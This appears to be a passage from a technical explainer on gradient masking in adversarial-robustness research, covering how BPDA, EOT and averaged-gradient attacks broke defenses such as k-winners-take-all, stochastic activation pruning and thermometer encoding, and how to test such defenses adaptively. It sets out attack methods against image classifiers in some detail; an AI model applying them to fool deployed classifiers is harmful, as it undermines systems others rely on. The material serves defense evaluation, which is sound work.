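Athalye and colleagues approximated each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the threshold and rises with the pixel value. At 0.66 the ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The six nonzero values change with the pixel, which is enough to guide an attack. Without adversarial training, a thermometer-encoded network's accuracy fell from 50% under the special attack to 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that ordinary adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoded network did worse because it had trained on examples from a weak attack.

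### Averaging over randomness

The remedy for stochastic gradients is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker runs the network several times on the same input, computes a gradient each time, averages them and takes a step along the average. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where t is the random change that the defense makes and E is the average over its possible values. In the randomized two-coordinate classifier, a single run gives the right direction for x₁ half the time, and an average of ten runs gives it about 99% of the time.

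One ICLR 2018 defense randomly enlarged and padded each photograph. Its inventors said an attack over many random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out using Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network erred in all ten runs.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) applies randomness to the activations themselves. Like k-WTA, it zeroes part of each layer and favors large values, but it chooses the survivors by lottery. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, took the idea from game theory, where the best strategy against an opponent who knows your methods is often to act at random. SAP gives each activation a probability p proportional to its size and makes r draws, with repeats allowed.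 An activation survives if at least one draw picks it, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ʳ.

SAP then divides each activation it keeps by the probability of keeping it, so that the activation's average over many runs stays the same. If a layer outputs (6, 3, 1) and r = 2, SAP keeps the three values with probabilities of 84%, 51% and 19%. One run might give (7.14, 5.88, 0) and the next (7.14, 0, 5.26). Because this scaling preserves the averages, SAP can be added to a trained network without retraining.

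Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP mostly with FGSM, using gradients averaged over several runs. Adding SAP to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when each colour value could change by up to 16, and by 7.9 points when it could change by up to 32. Athalye and colleagues later reported that an iterative attack, which averaged ten gradients at every step, cut SAP's accuracy to 9% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

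*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reports that Athalye and colleagues got that result by attacking an implementation of SAP with a flaw that made it artificially weak. Their attack does not work on a correct version, but a new attack based on BPDA reduces its accuracy to 0.1%. One working attack is enough to break a defense, so SAP is broken. For two years, however, the published evidence for this was an attack on the flawed implementation.

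### Three hard cases

A small gradient can result from robustness as well as from masking. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.18 is above zero. At (0.5, 0.8) its score is 0.2, the same as the original classifier's, but its gradient is a tenth as large. Changing each coordinate by up to 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.03, so the output stays "yes". This classifier is robust because its gradient is small everywhere and its score never jumps. The rounded classifier has an even smaller gradient, but its score changes only in jumps, which the gradient doesn't reflect.

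Real robust networks follow the same pattern to some extent. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the gradients of robust classifiers cluster much closer to zero than those of ordinary ones. But training directly for small gradients gives only limited robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with a strong penalty on its gradients. The network kept 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, where ordinary networks kept none, but it classified only 63.5% of unaltered images correctly.

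A network can also have masked gradients and still be partly robust. A network that Gomes trained on FGSM examples shows almost pure masking. It correctly classified 71% of unaltered images, 88.5% of images altered by FGSM and 0% of images altered by PGD, so the FGSM changes made images easier to classify. A network trained with Adversarial Interpolation, a published method, kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack. Masking had inflated the PGD figure by at least 34.5 points, but some of the remaining 39% is probably real robustness, since AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Gomes argues for treating masking as a matter of degree.

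Even ordinary adversarial training can mask gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, does so under some training settings.

In the last case, the software can differentiate the code, but the gradient still misleads. "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" (ICLR 2018) studies a measure for detecting adversarial examples that compares an image's activations with those of its nearest neighbors in a batch of clean images. The paper reports that every attempt to fool the detector by following its gradient failed. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the choice of neighbors. The gradient shows how to move relative to the current neighbors, but as the image moves, other images take their place and the gradient no longer applies.

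The same thing happens in k-WTA when the winners change. But Athalye and colleagues easily beat the detector without using its gradient. They built adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Hidden gradients and secret keys

A cipher can be secure even though every encrypted message has a key that opens it, because the key is hard to find. A network whose adversarial examples are very hard to find might seem secure for the same reason.

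The comparison with ciphers fails once the network is public. A cipher's designers publish the algorithm but keep the key, which they draw at random from more possibilities than anyone could try. Publishing a network's weights leaves nothing secret. The gradient only summarizes how the network responds to small changes, so an attacker who finds it useless can measure those responses directly or use BPDA to approximate a more useful gradient. Hiding the gradient would count as security only if the defender had good evidence that every practical search fails, not just a search along the gradient. k-WTA's theorem about densely packed edges doesn't provide this evidence, because it doesn't address how long a search must take. Modest delays don't help either. Athalye and colleagues note that a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

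A company could keep the weights secret and let people use the network only through queries. Athalye and colleagues accept this as a threat model, provided the attacker knows the architecture and the training method. But an attacker can learn enough from queries to fool the network. Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's machine learning services and attacked them using only the labels they returned. After 800 queries, changes of 0.3 to each pixel made the Amazon model misclassify 96.19% of the altered digits and the Google model 88.94%. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes an attack on defenses that obfuscate gradients. The attack needs the target's logits but not its weights, training data or any details of the defense.

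Separately trained networks share many mistakes, so an attacker can learn a lot about a target network by training a substitute. This differs from cryptography, where someone who generates their own cipher key learns nothing about anyone else's.

Random choices made at run time are closer to a real decryption key, since the attacker can't know them in advance. But the attacker doesn't have to match them exactly, as they would a key. They only need an adversarial example that works for most of the random choices, which is what Expectation over Transformation (EOT) looks for.

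### Masking in work from 2025 and 2026

Quantization stores a network's weights, and often its activations, as low-precision integers to save memory and time. A quantized network therefore resembles the rounded toy classifier, but it rounds thousands of numbers instead of one. By 2020 researchers already knew of the problem in binarized networks, the most extreme case, which use only two values. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, 2020) describes this work and concludes that the advantage of binarized networks over full-precision ones was only apparent.

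*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) finds that 2-bit and 4-bit networks are more accurate than full-precision ones under small pixel changes, but their accuracy falls more steeply as the changes grow. Quantization also gave little protection against adversarial patches (conspicuous patterns placed on part of an image) built on the full-precision version. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that quantized language models can also seem more robust than they are. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a simple gradient attack seems to fail, but an attacker can build the attack on a full-precision copy and transfer it to the quantized model.

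Masking can also hurt defenders by making a model harder to audit, whether or not it makes the model harder to attack. Neural Cleanse uses gradients to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that it worked on full-precision models but failed on 8-bit ones, and attributes the failure partly to flat regions where the gradient vanishes.

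Diffusion-based defenses combine randomness with very long computations. They add noise to an image, remove it over many steps with a diffusion model (the kind of network used to generate pictures) and classify the result. Early tests overstated their robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews two re-evaluations that measured robust accuracy at 46.84% and 45.83%, and a later one that measured 16.8% after removing the effect of randomness. The lower figure shows that much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the random choices. Because it assumes a stronger attacker who does know them, it doesn't show that the other two figures were wrong.

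The gradient through such a defense is hard to compute correctly. *NADD* (2026), which proposes its own diffusion defense, points out that one earlier defense was evaluated without the diffusion model's gradients and another with inexact ones. Some newer defenses also use a gradient of their own while cleaning the image. *TARO* (2026) explains that an attacker must then account for how changes to the image alter that inner gradient and also average over the randomness.

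Defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it can also mask gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested this by replacing one compressor's gradient with random noise. The results barely changed, so the attack had been getting almost no information from the real gradient. But not all of the apparent robustness came from masking. With another compressor, making the rebuilt images more realistic improved robustness without making the loss surface any rougher.

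Most of these papers treat masking as a fault in the evaluation, but elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) present it as a benefit in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic, and found that attacks succeeded less often on networks with ReLU than on those with the smoother activation functions Tanh and ELU. They attribute this to gradient masking, because ReLU's derivative is exactly zero for negative inputs, which cuts off some of the paths an attack would follow. They therefore recommend ReLU as part of an "inherently robust" design.

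elShehaby and Matrawy's explanation weakens the recommendation. All three of their attacks use gradients, so if masking is the reason for ReLU's advantage, the tests do not show that ReLU networks have fewer adversarial examples. They could have checked by transferring attacks from the Tanh and ELU networks they had already trained, or by using BPDA with a smooth version of ReLU. The rest of their design may hold up better. It uses about 30 input features instead of 123, which gives an attacker fewer inputs to change and less room to shift the score. They also argue that real intruders can't obtain a detector's gradients and that simple blind changes to the traffic are the more practical threat. Masking gradients does not protect against such changes, because making them doesn't require gradients.

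## How an adaptive attack broke k-winners-take-all, and what happened to similar defenses

Most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident, but k-WTA does it on purpose. By 2020, researchers had come to see masking as a flaw that a better attack would expose, so a masking defense that worked would have overturned that view. Tramèr and colleagues chose to attack k-WTA for this reason. They used the code that Xiao and colleagues had released and reduced k-WTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without adversarial training and to 0.16% with it.

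### Gaps in the original tests

Tramèr and colleagues first read the k-WTA evaluation for reasons it might have missed adversarial examples. Their biggest concern was the lack of attacks that query the network without using its gradients. Xiao and colleagues did run one, Boundary Attack++, but stopped it at 1,000 queries per image. Such attacks can match gradient attacks only if they run until they stop improving.

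Xiao and colleagues had relied more on transfer attacks from separately trained copies of the network. Networks with the same design can differ a great deal internally if they start from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. The claimed robust accuracy for k-WTA was 13.1% without adversarial training and about 50% with it.

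The gradient attacks had problems too. They ran for only 20 to 40 steps, which may have been too few, and nobody repeated them from new starting points, although doing so often lowers accuracy by another 10% or more. Two of them, C&W and DeepFool, measure the change in straight-line distance (the L2 norm), whereas the evaluation capped the change to each value. These two should have done much worse than the attacks tuned to the right distance. In the k-WTA results, the two kinds often came within a few points of each other, which suggests that the attacks with the right distance weren't working properly either.

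The paper also did not plot accuracy against the size of the allowed change. Such a plot can reveal masking, because accuracy should fall to zero once the attacker can change the image without limit.

### From 400 steps to 20,000 samples

Tramèr and colleagues tested the ResNet-18 networks with γ = 0.1, the setting with the best published results, and limited perturbations to 8/255. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly instead of climbing, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

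They then moved an image in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. Within a 0.1% change to the input, the gap stayed roughly constant for a short distance, jumped to a new level, stayed there and jumped again. A gradient describes only the plateau around the current input, and the attacker's next step lands on a different one.

Their solution was to average the gradient over a neighborhood wide enough to cover many plateaus. Up to a constant factor, the attack computes

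g(x) = Σ [∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ)],

where the sum runs over 10,000 random disturbances δ. Using each δ with both signs gives 20,000 noisy copies of the image. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8/255, the same size as the attacker's limit. The noisy copies serve only to find a direction, and the adversarial image itself stays within the limit. The attack takes 100 steps, so it needs two million gradient computations per image, 50,000 times as many as a 40-step PGD run.

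The two-unit layer with k = 1 shows how averaging gradients can help an attacker. Suppose the units have values of 1.00 and 0.99, and their weights in the next layer are 2 and 5. Following the gradient lowers only the first value, so the second becomes the larger and the next layer's result rises instead of falling. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to both values, the second is larger about 41% of the time, and the average gradient is roughly (1.2, 2.0). An attacker who follows this average lowers both values by 0.02, so the first stays larger and the result falls from 2.00 to 1.96.

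Averaging gradients fails on some masked networks. On the rounded two-coordinate classifier, for example, nearly every gradient is zero, so the average is zero too. With k-WTA, gradients at nearby points are evidently similar enough for their average to be useful.

This is a white-box attack, because the formula requires backpropagation through the network. Tramèr and colleagues set out to build a black-box attack, and they still call it that in one of their closing exercises. A real black-box version would estimate the direction from the network's scores on the noisy copies.

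Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network without adversarial training, and from about 50% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defenses they had broken. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and that group, unnamed in the paper, did not respond. Xiao and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply.

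### Why adversarial training got worse

In Xiao and colleagues' own tests, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ReLU kept 43.6% accuracy. Networks like this hold up fairly well under stronger attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that the network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points below the original figure. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA therefore removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

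Adversarial training needs a strong attack to train against, but on a k-WTA network PGD often finds an image that is much less damaging than the worst allowed one. The network learns to classify these weak examples correctly, so the training loss falls even though the strong examples never appear in training. Thermometer encoding had failed in the same way.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, and they advise training against a strong attack adapted to the defense. For k-WTA, that could mean training against the averaged attack. The full version would be impractical because it takes two million gradient computations per image, and it isn't clear that a k-WTA network trained this way would be more robust than one with ReLU.

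### Where the argument for k-WTA fails

Xiao and colleagues had argued that the strongest attacks follow gradients and that attacks without gradients are weaker. Croce and Hein's results test this directly because they report each part of AutoAttack separately. The k-WTA network they tested had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, the figure Xiao and colleagues gave for an adversarially trained DenseNet-121.

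| Attack | Uses gradients | k-WTA network | Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.28% | 87.14% |
| APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size | Yes | 39.99% | 44.75% |
| APGD aimed at particular wrong classes | Yes | 32.34% | 44.28% |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change | Yes | 79.28% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries | No | 20.44% | 53.10% |
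| All four combined | – | 18.50% | 44.04% |

Square Attack did the least damage to the ordinary adversarially trained network and the most to the k-WTA network. FAB, which treats the boundary between classes as locally flat, found no adversarial examples on k-WTA. An attack's rank on ordinary networks is therefore a poor guide to its rank on a network designed to hide its gradient. Xiao and colleagues' test with Boundary Attack++ had suggested that k-WTA was more robust, but it made a fifth as many queries and used only labels, whereas Square Attack also uses scores.

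AutoAttack would have exposed most of the overstated robustness without being adapted to k-WTA. But it still left 18.5% accuracy, while the averaged attack reduced the adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy to almost zero. The two tests used different networks, so this comparison is only approximate.

Xiao and colleagues were right that the gradient at a single point is a poor guide, but wrong to infer that gradients are useless, because an average over many points can still give the attacker a useful direction. The same result weakens their claim that no smooth function approximates k-WTA well enough to provide a substitute gradient. An attacker only needs to know how the loss tends to change over a distance comparable to the largest perturbation allowed, not which units win at every point. Tramèr and colleagues leave another possible attack as an exercise, which is to build adversarial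 examples on a less sparse k-WTA network, whose output fluctuates less, and transfer them to the sparser one.

k-WTA also fails against attackers who can't see the weights. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested it without adversarial training on a 56-layer network. Their attacker asks the target to label the training images, trains a small ReLU network to imitate those labels, and builds adversarial examples on the imitation. They used six attack methods, each in one version that seeks any wrong answer and one that seeks a specific wrong answer. With all the CIFAR-10 training images available to the attacker, k-WTA scored below the undefended network in all twelve tests. Under the momentum attack that seeks any wrong answer, the undefended network classified 25.9% of the adversarial examples correctly and the k-WTA network 13.5%.

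Mahmood and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the k-WTA network's lower accuracy on unaltered images (87.5% compared with 92.8%), which they blame on differences between two software packages. That 5.3-point gap can't easily explain the whole difference, since k-WTA trailed by 12 to 17 points in six of the tests. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, the two networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, but k-WTA still did worse in eleven of the twelve tests, though usually by less than five points.

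The study also helps explain Xiao and colleagues' encouraging transfer results. When the attacker trained the substitute on the original labels without querying the target, the same momentum attack left both CIFAR-10 networks at about 38% accuracy. Querying the target made the attack stronger on both, but k-WTA's accuracy fell about twice as much. An attacker can find many of k-WTA's adversarial examples by using a ReLU network trained to copy its outputs, although Xiao and colleagues had concluded that ReLU and k-WTA networks have largely separate adversarial examples.

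### Jumps are a weakness in themselves

A classifier is easier to make robust if its logits change slowly around each input, but a k-WTA network's logits jump. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that these jumps could make the network less robust than an ordinary one, because a jump can produce the wrong answer even where the ordinary network would be correct and confident.

Xiao and colleagues had found that random changes did not lower accuracy, so jumps to the wrong answer must be rare in random directions, but an attacker who searches for them can still find them.

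Jumps also rule out the simplest kind of proof. The two-coordinate classifier has a certificate because a small change to the input can move its score only slightly. k-WTA's jumps don't get smaller as the input change does, so no bound of this form exists. The network could still be robust if the right class stayed ahead after every jump, but k-WTA does nothing to make that happen.

### Random winners

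Stochastic local winner-take-all networks divide each layer into small blocks of units and pick one winner per block at random, favoring larger values. The other units output zero. In a block with values 1.0 and 0.5, the unit with 1.0 might win 62% of the time. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) combined this rule with a method that drops parts of the network, and reported better accuracy under various attacks with far fewer trained weights.

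Reported robustness increased when the networks also received adversarial training. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports 74.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for its smallest network. An archived leaderboard, *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10*, lists a larger version first at 82.6%, compared with 68.06% for the best entry using a different method.

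The strongest test in the 2021 paper combines AutoAttack with Expectation over Transformation, averaging over 20 runs, and the networks reportedly kept their lead. Averaging accounts for the randomness, but the attack was not tailored to how these networks choose winners. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022), which presents the same results, explains that the changing winners can change the output from run to run and so obstruct the attacker, an explanation that describes masking rather than robustness.

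There are good reasons to doubt the scores. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) studied networks that apply random changes to the image before classifying it, and found that AutoAttack with averaging was much weaker against them than attacks designed for randomized networks. AutoAttack's mode for such networks, which averages over 20 runs, still gave accuracies of about 84% and 86%. An attack that used BPDA eventually broke stochastic activation pruning, which also picks surviving units at random.

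The 82.6% claimed in 2021 is also suspiciously high. It is about seven points above the best CIFAR-10 figure in Bunzel's 2026 list, 75.28%. An overestimate seems much more likely than a breakthrough that the field ignored. An adaptive attack could keep the random draws on the forward pass, use each unit's probability of winning in their place when computing gradients, and average over many more runs.

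### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks limit activations more severely, because each unit can only spike or not spike. A unit adds up its input over time, spikes when the total crosses a threshold, and then resets to zero. With a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.40 at each of eight time steps, a unit spikes at the third and sixth steps. Raising the input to 0.45 doesn't change this, but at 0.51 the unit spikes every second step, four times instead of two. Like the rounded classifier's output, the unit's output therefore stays flat over some ranges of input and changes suddenly between them.

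To train such a network, engineers already have to replace the missing gradient with a surrogate gradient, much as an attacker does in BPDA. The surrogate is often a triangle centered on the threshold, so units close to firing get the largest gradient.

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, warn that researchers often attack a spiking network with the same surrogate gradient they used to train it. That surrogate may work poorly for an attack, and the attack's failure can then be mistaken for robustness. Their own attack tries surrogates of several shapes and widths on each image until one succeeds. With perturbations limited to 4/255, a network with 90% of its connections removed kept 15.7% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under an earlier attack designed for spiking networks, but 9.2% under theirs.

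This was an adaptive test, and the network held up better than k-WTA did under its own. Schmolli and colleagues claim to combine robustness with low energy use, and they get the robustness mainly by converting a conventional network that has already had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the converted network kept 21.1% accuracy under the strongest gradient attack and 36.3% under Square Attack with 5,000 queries. The gradient attack was stronger than Square Attack, the reverse of the pattern on k-WTA, so there is less sign of gradient masking.

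The spikes themselves add little consistent robustness. The spiking network was slightly more accurate than its conventional counterpart under the strongest gradient attacks at 8/255 (21.1% compared with 19.3%), but much less accurate at 2/255 (62.6% compared with 79.4%). Stronger adversarial training before the conversion had a larger effect. It raised the spiking network's accuracy at 8/255 under PGD with several surrogates from 26.1% to 40.0%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 89.5% to 83.2%.

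### Learned activation masks

Some recent defenses learn which activations to turn down instead of keeping a fixed number. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, cite the failure of k-WTA as their reason for avoiding a hard top-k rule. Their module, A3, learns a mask over a layer's channels (the grids of numbers that its filters produce) and shrinks each channel by an amount that software can differentiate. Let s₁ be the total size of the layer's activations and s₂ the part in the channels that the mask selects. A3 computes

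f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁),

then multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 100 and s₂ is 50, f is about 0.85, so the selected channels shrink to 15% of their size and the others to 85%. During training, a second copy of the layer enlarges the channels instead, and the training loss rewards the network for doing better with the shrunken version.

A3 raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. It improved the AutoAttack score in all 18 combinations of data set, network and training method, by between 0.9 and 4.3 points. Two older modules that suppress channels, CAS and CIFS, lowered the AutoAttack score in all 18 combinations, even though they often raised accuracy under PGD.

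In one experiment, Gonçalves and colleagues trained a network with A3 and then switched the module off for testing. Accuracy was 51.56% under PGD and 46.72% under AutoAttack. Switching the module back on added 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.56 under AutoAttack. Most of the improvement under AutoAttack therefore seems to come from the way A3 changes training, while the rule on activations, though differentiable, seems mainly to make PGD less effective.

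The A3 evaluation uses only standard attacks, the strongest being AutoAttack, and none designed for A3. A next test would be to build adversarial examples with the module switched off and try them with it on. If those examples lowered accuracy more than PGD run on the full network, much of the remaining advantage under PGD would be due to gradient masking.

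## How to test an activation constraint adversarially

AutoAttack exposed most of k-WTA's overstated robustness, but only an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for k-WTA brought its accuracy close to zero. An attack is adaptive if someone designed it for a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. A strong or recent attack isn't necessarily adaptive. A million steps of PGD would achieve nothing against the rounded two-coordinate classifier, but an attacker who knows that it rounds to the nearest 0.01 can choose steps large enough to measure the slope.

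Carlini and colleagues explain that the best existing attacks are not enough to test a new defense. Researchers developed them, and chose their default settings, by trying them on existing defenses, so those attacks may work poorly on a new one. Once a defense is finished, its inventors should therefore think of every attack that might beat it and show that each one fails. The attacks must stay within the defense's threat model. An attack that succeeds by making larger changes than the defense claims to withstand is useful to know about, but it doesn't disprove the claim.

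### Thirteen defenses that had passed their own tests

Researchers increasingly tried to follow this advice, and the share of new defenses published with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. To find out whether the defenses had become robust as a result, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. They lowered the accuracy of every one substantially below the published figure, and most gave no more protection than the baseline model they were built on. The paper includes every defense they initially selected, so they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks. They write that almost all of the thirteen had been tested with adaptive attacks by their designers, though their own case studies describe three that had not.

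The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. One defense rejected an image if random noise changed its label, or if turning it into an adversarial example took too many steps. Its inventors attacked it by optimizing a sum of four loss terms, which is very hard. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary PGD to make an image that the network misclassified with high confidence. They then searched the straight line between that image and the original for a point that passed both checks, and often found one.

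An attack should also target the whole defense. Another of the thirteen defenses compressed each image before classifying it. Its inventors tested it with adversarial examples built against the classifier alone, and compressing those examples made many of them fail. Attacking both parts together required changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as the 15 needed for an undefended network.

An attack that runs through every component of a defense can still use a loss function that includes only some of them. A third defense computed each class's logit from four terms. Three of them hardly varied between classes, so Tramèr and colleagues targeted the fourth with PGD and cut accuracy to below 5%.

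Tramèr and colleagues' most general lesson is that a higher loss should always mean a more successful attack, and they call such a loss consistent. One defense had a detector for each class and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. Suppose the classifier mistakes an altered cat for a truck, the truck detector scores it 0.2, the dog detector scores it 0.7, and the cutoff is 0.5. The defense's inventors tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes, so it might push the dog score to 0.9. The loss would rise, but the defense would still reject the image because the truck score is below the cutoff. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target class, raised only that class's detector score, and repeated this for every wrong class. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another.

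These lessons are guides, and an attack can succeed without following all of them. Apart from k-WTA, the defense closest to an activation constraint was EMPIR, which takes a majority vote of three networks, two of which store each activation in only 2 bits. Its inventors reported 13.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran PGD on the average. That loss is inconsistent with the majority vote, because one very confident network can dominate the average even if the other two outvote it. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the much tighter limit of 0.031.

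### Signs that an attack is failing

When an attack finds nothing, a tester can't tell whether the network is robust. But the tester can compare two attacks when they know in advance which should do better. If that attack does worse, at least one of the two is missing adversarial examples.

**More steps and restarts.** Extra computation should stop helping once an attack has converged. One of the thirteen defenses trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its inventors reported 48.4% accuracy against ten-step attacks at a limit of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and using 250 reduced it to 10%, where it stayed with more steps. Attacking each image three times from different random starting points reduced it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified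 image and moves back towards the original along the boundary between classes. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack reduced it to 0%. The convergence of single-start PGD at 10% therefore showed only that more steps would not improve that particular attack.

Every change allowed at one limit is also allowed at a larger one, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the limit grows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives all these grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it is right at most 10% of the time.

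A defense based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5. Its inventors cited the drop in accuracy at larger perturbations as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have dropped much further. It didn't because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable. A corrected attack reduced accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

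Passing this check is weak evidence that a network is free of gradient masking. Gomes ran PGD with no limit on the perturbation against 25 networks, six of which showed other signs of masking. Five of those six still passed, with accuracy falling to zero, and the sixth kept only 4%.

An attacker who has the weights can do everything an attacker with only queries can do, so if a gradient-free search finds more adversarial examples than a gradient attack, the gradient attack is making poor use of its extra information. Square Attack clearly exposed this problem on k-WTA. A weak search can miss it. On two published defenses that mask gradients, Gomes used a gradient-free method with 256 samples at each of 15 steps, and it left accuracy only half a point lower than PGD did. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both defenses from about 70% to 39%.

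If adversarial examples made on one network fail against a separately trained one, that is only weak evidence that the second network is robust. A better test makes the examples on a copy of the target that keeps its weights and changes only the part that might hide the gradient. For an activation constraint, the tester could let more units stay active, replace the rule with ReLU or switch it off. Many of the examples should also work on the target because the weights are the same. If they fool it more often than a direct attack does, the constraint was obstructing the direct attack. In the error-correcting defense, some of the steps that spoiled the gradient cancelled out, so removing them left the model's answers unchanged.

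**Plots of the loss.** Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for many images. In undefended networks the loss rises quickly and stays high, and in robust ones it rises only a little. In masked networks it rises sharply very close to the image and then drops, so a single large step overshoots. A plot can also suggest a better attack. After Tramèr and colleagues saw plateaus in the loss of k-WTA, they averaged gradients over a wider area.

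An attack designed for a defense should do much better than one that ignores it. One of the thirteen defenses Tramèr and colleagues tested blends each image with several others before classifying it. Its inventors designed an attack that averaged the results of several failed attacks, and on one network it did only about as well as an attack that ignored the blending. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the gradient through the blending at every step, accuracy on the strongest network fell from roughly 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% it had without blending.

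AutoAttack needs no tuning and combines some of these checks, including a gradient-free search. According to Talluri, its inventors re-tested more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. This makes it a good minimum standard, but it is still a fixed set of attacks.

### Proposing with the gradient, accepting on the loss

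PGD follows the gradient at each step, whether or not the loss improves. In the two-unit k-WTA layer, a step along the gradient makes the other unit the winner, so the next layer's result rises when the attacker wanted it to fall. An attack that measured the result before accepting a step would reject this one and try another, such as lowering both values at once.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) builds an attack on this principle for a threat model in which the attacker may change only a few pixels, but to any value. The attack uses the gradient to propose which pixels to change and how, with some randomness so that it doesn't follow a bad ranking too closely. It keeps a change only if the measured loss improves.

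A calculation in the paper shows how much the acceptance rule matters when the gradient is useless. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels and the attacker may change 20 of them. Changing any of 50 particular pixels would help, and success requires changing 10 of those 50. An attack that accepts every step would succeed about once in 70 million steps. One that picks pixels at random but keeps only improvements would need about 300 steps on average.

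Experiments support this. An earlier gradient attack failed to break 75% to 84% of images on two networks trained against it, while a random search that kept only improvements failed on 35% to 61%. In 17 of 18 settings, the new attack beat the standard three-attack ensemble or came within one point of it. The new attack used 3 units of computation per image, while the ensemble used up to 7. Without its acceptance rule, the new attack failed to break 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images.

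The tests did not include k-WTA or the usual L-infinity limit. The method also needs changes large enough to affect the loss. On the rounded classifier, a change of 0.001 usually doesn't move the score at all, so the attack would have no improvement to accept.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers invent an activation constraint and test it on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common. The first four tests use the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

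| Test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 48% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 39% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps with several random restarts | 33% |
| Gradient-free search | 14% |
| PGD with restarts, limit raised to 0.5 | 22% |

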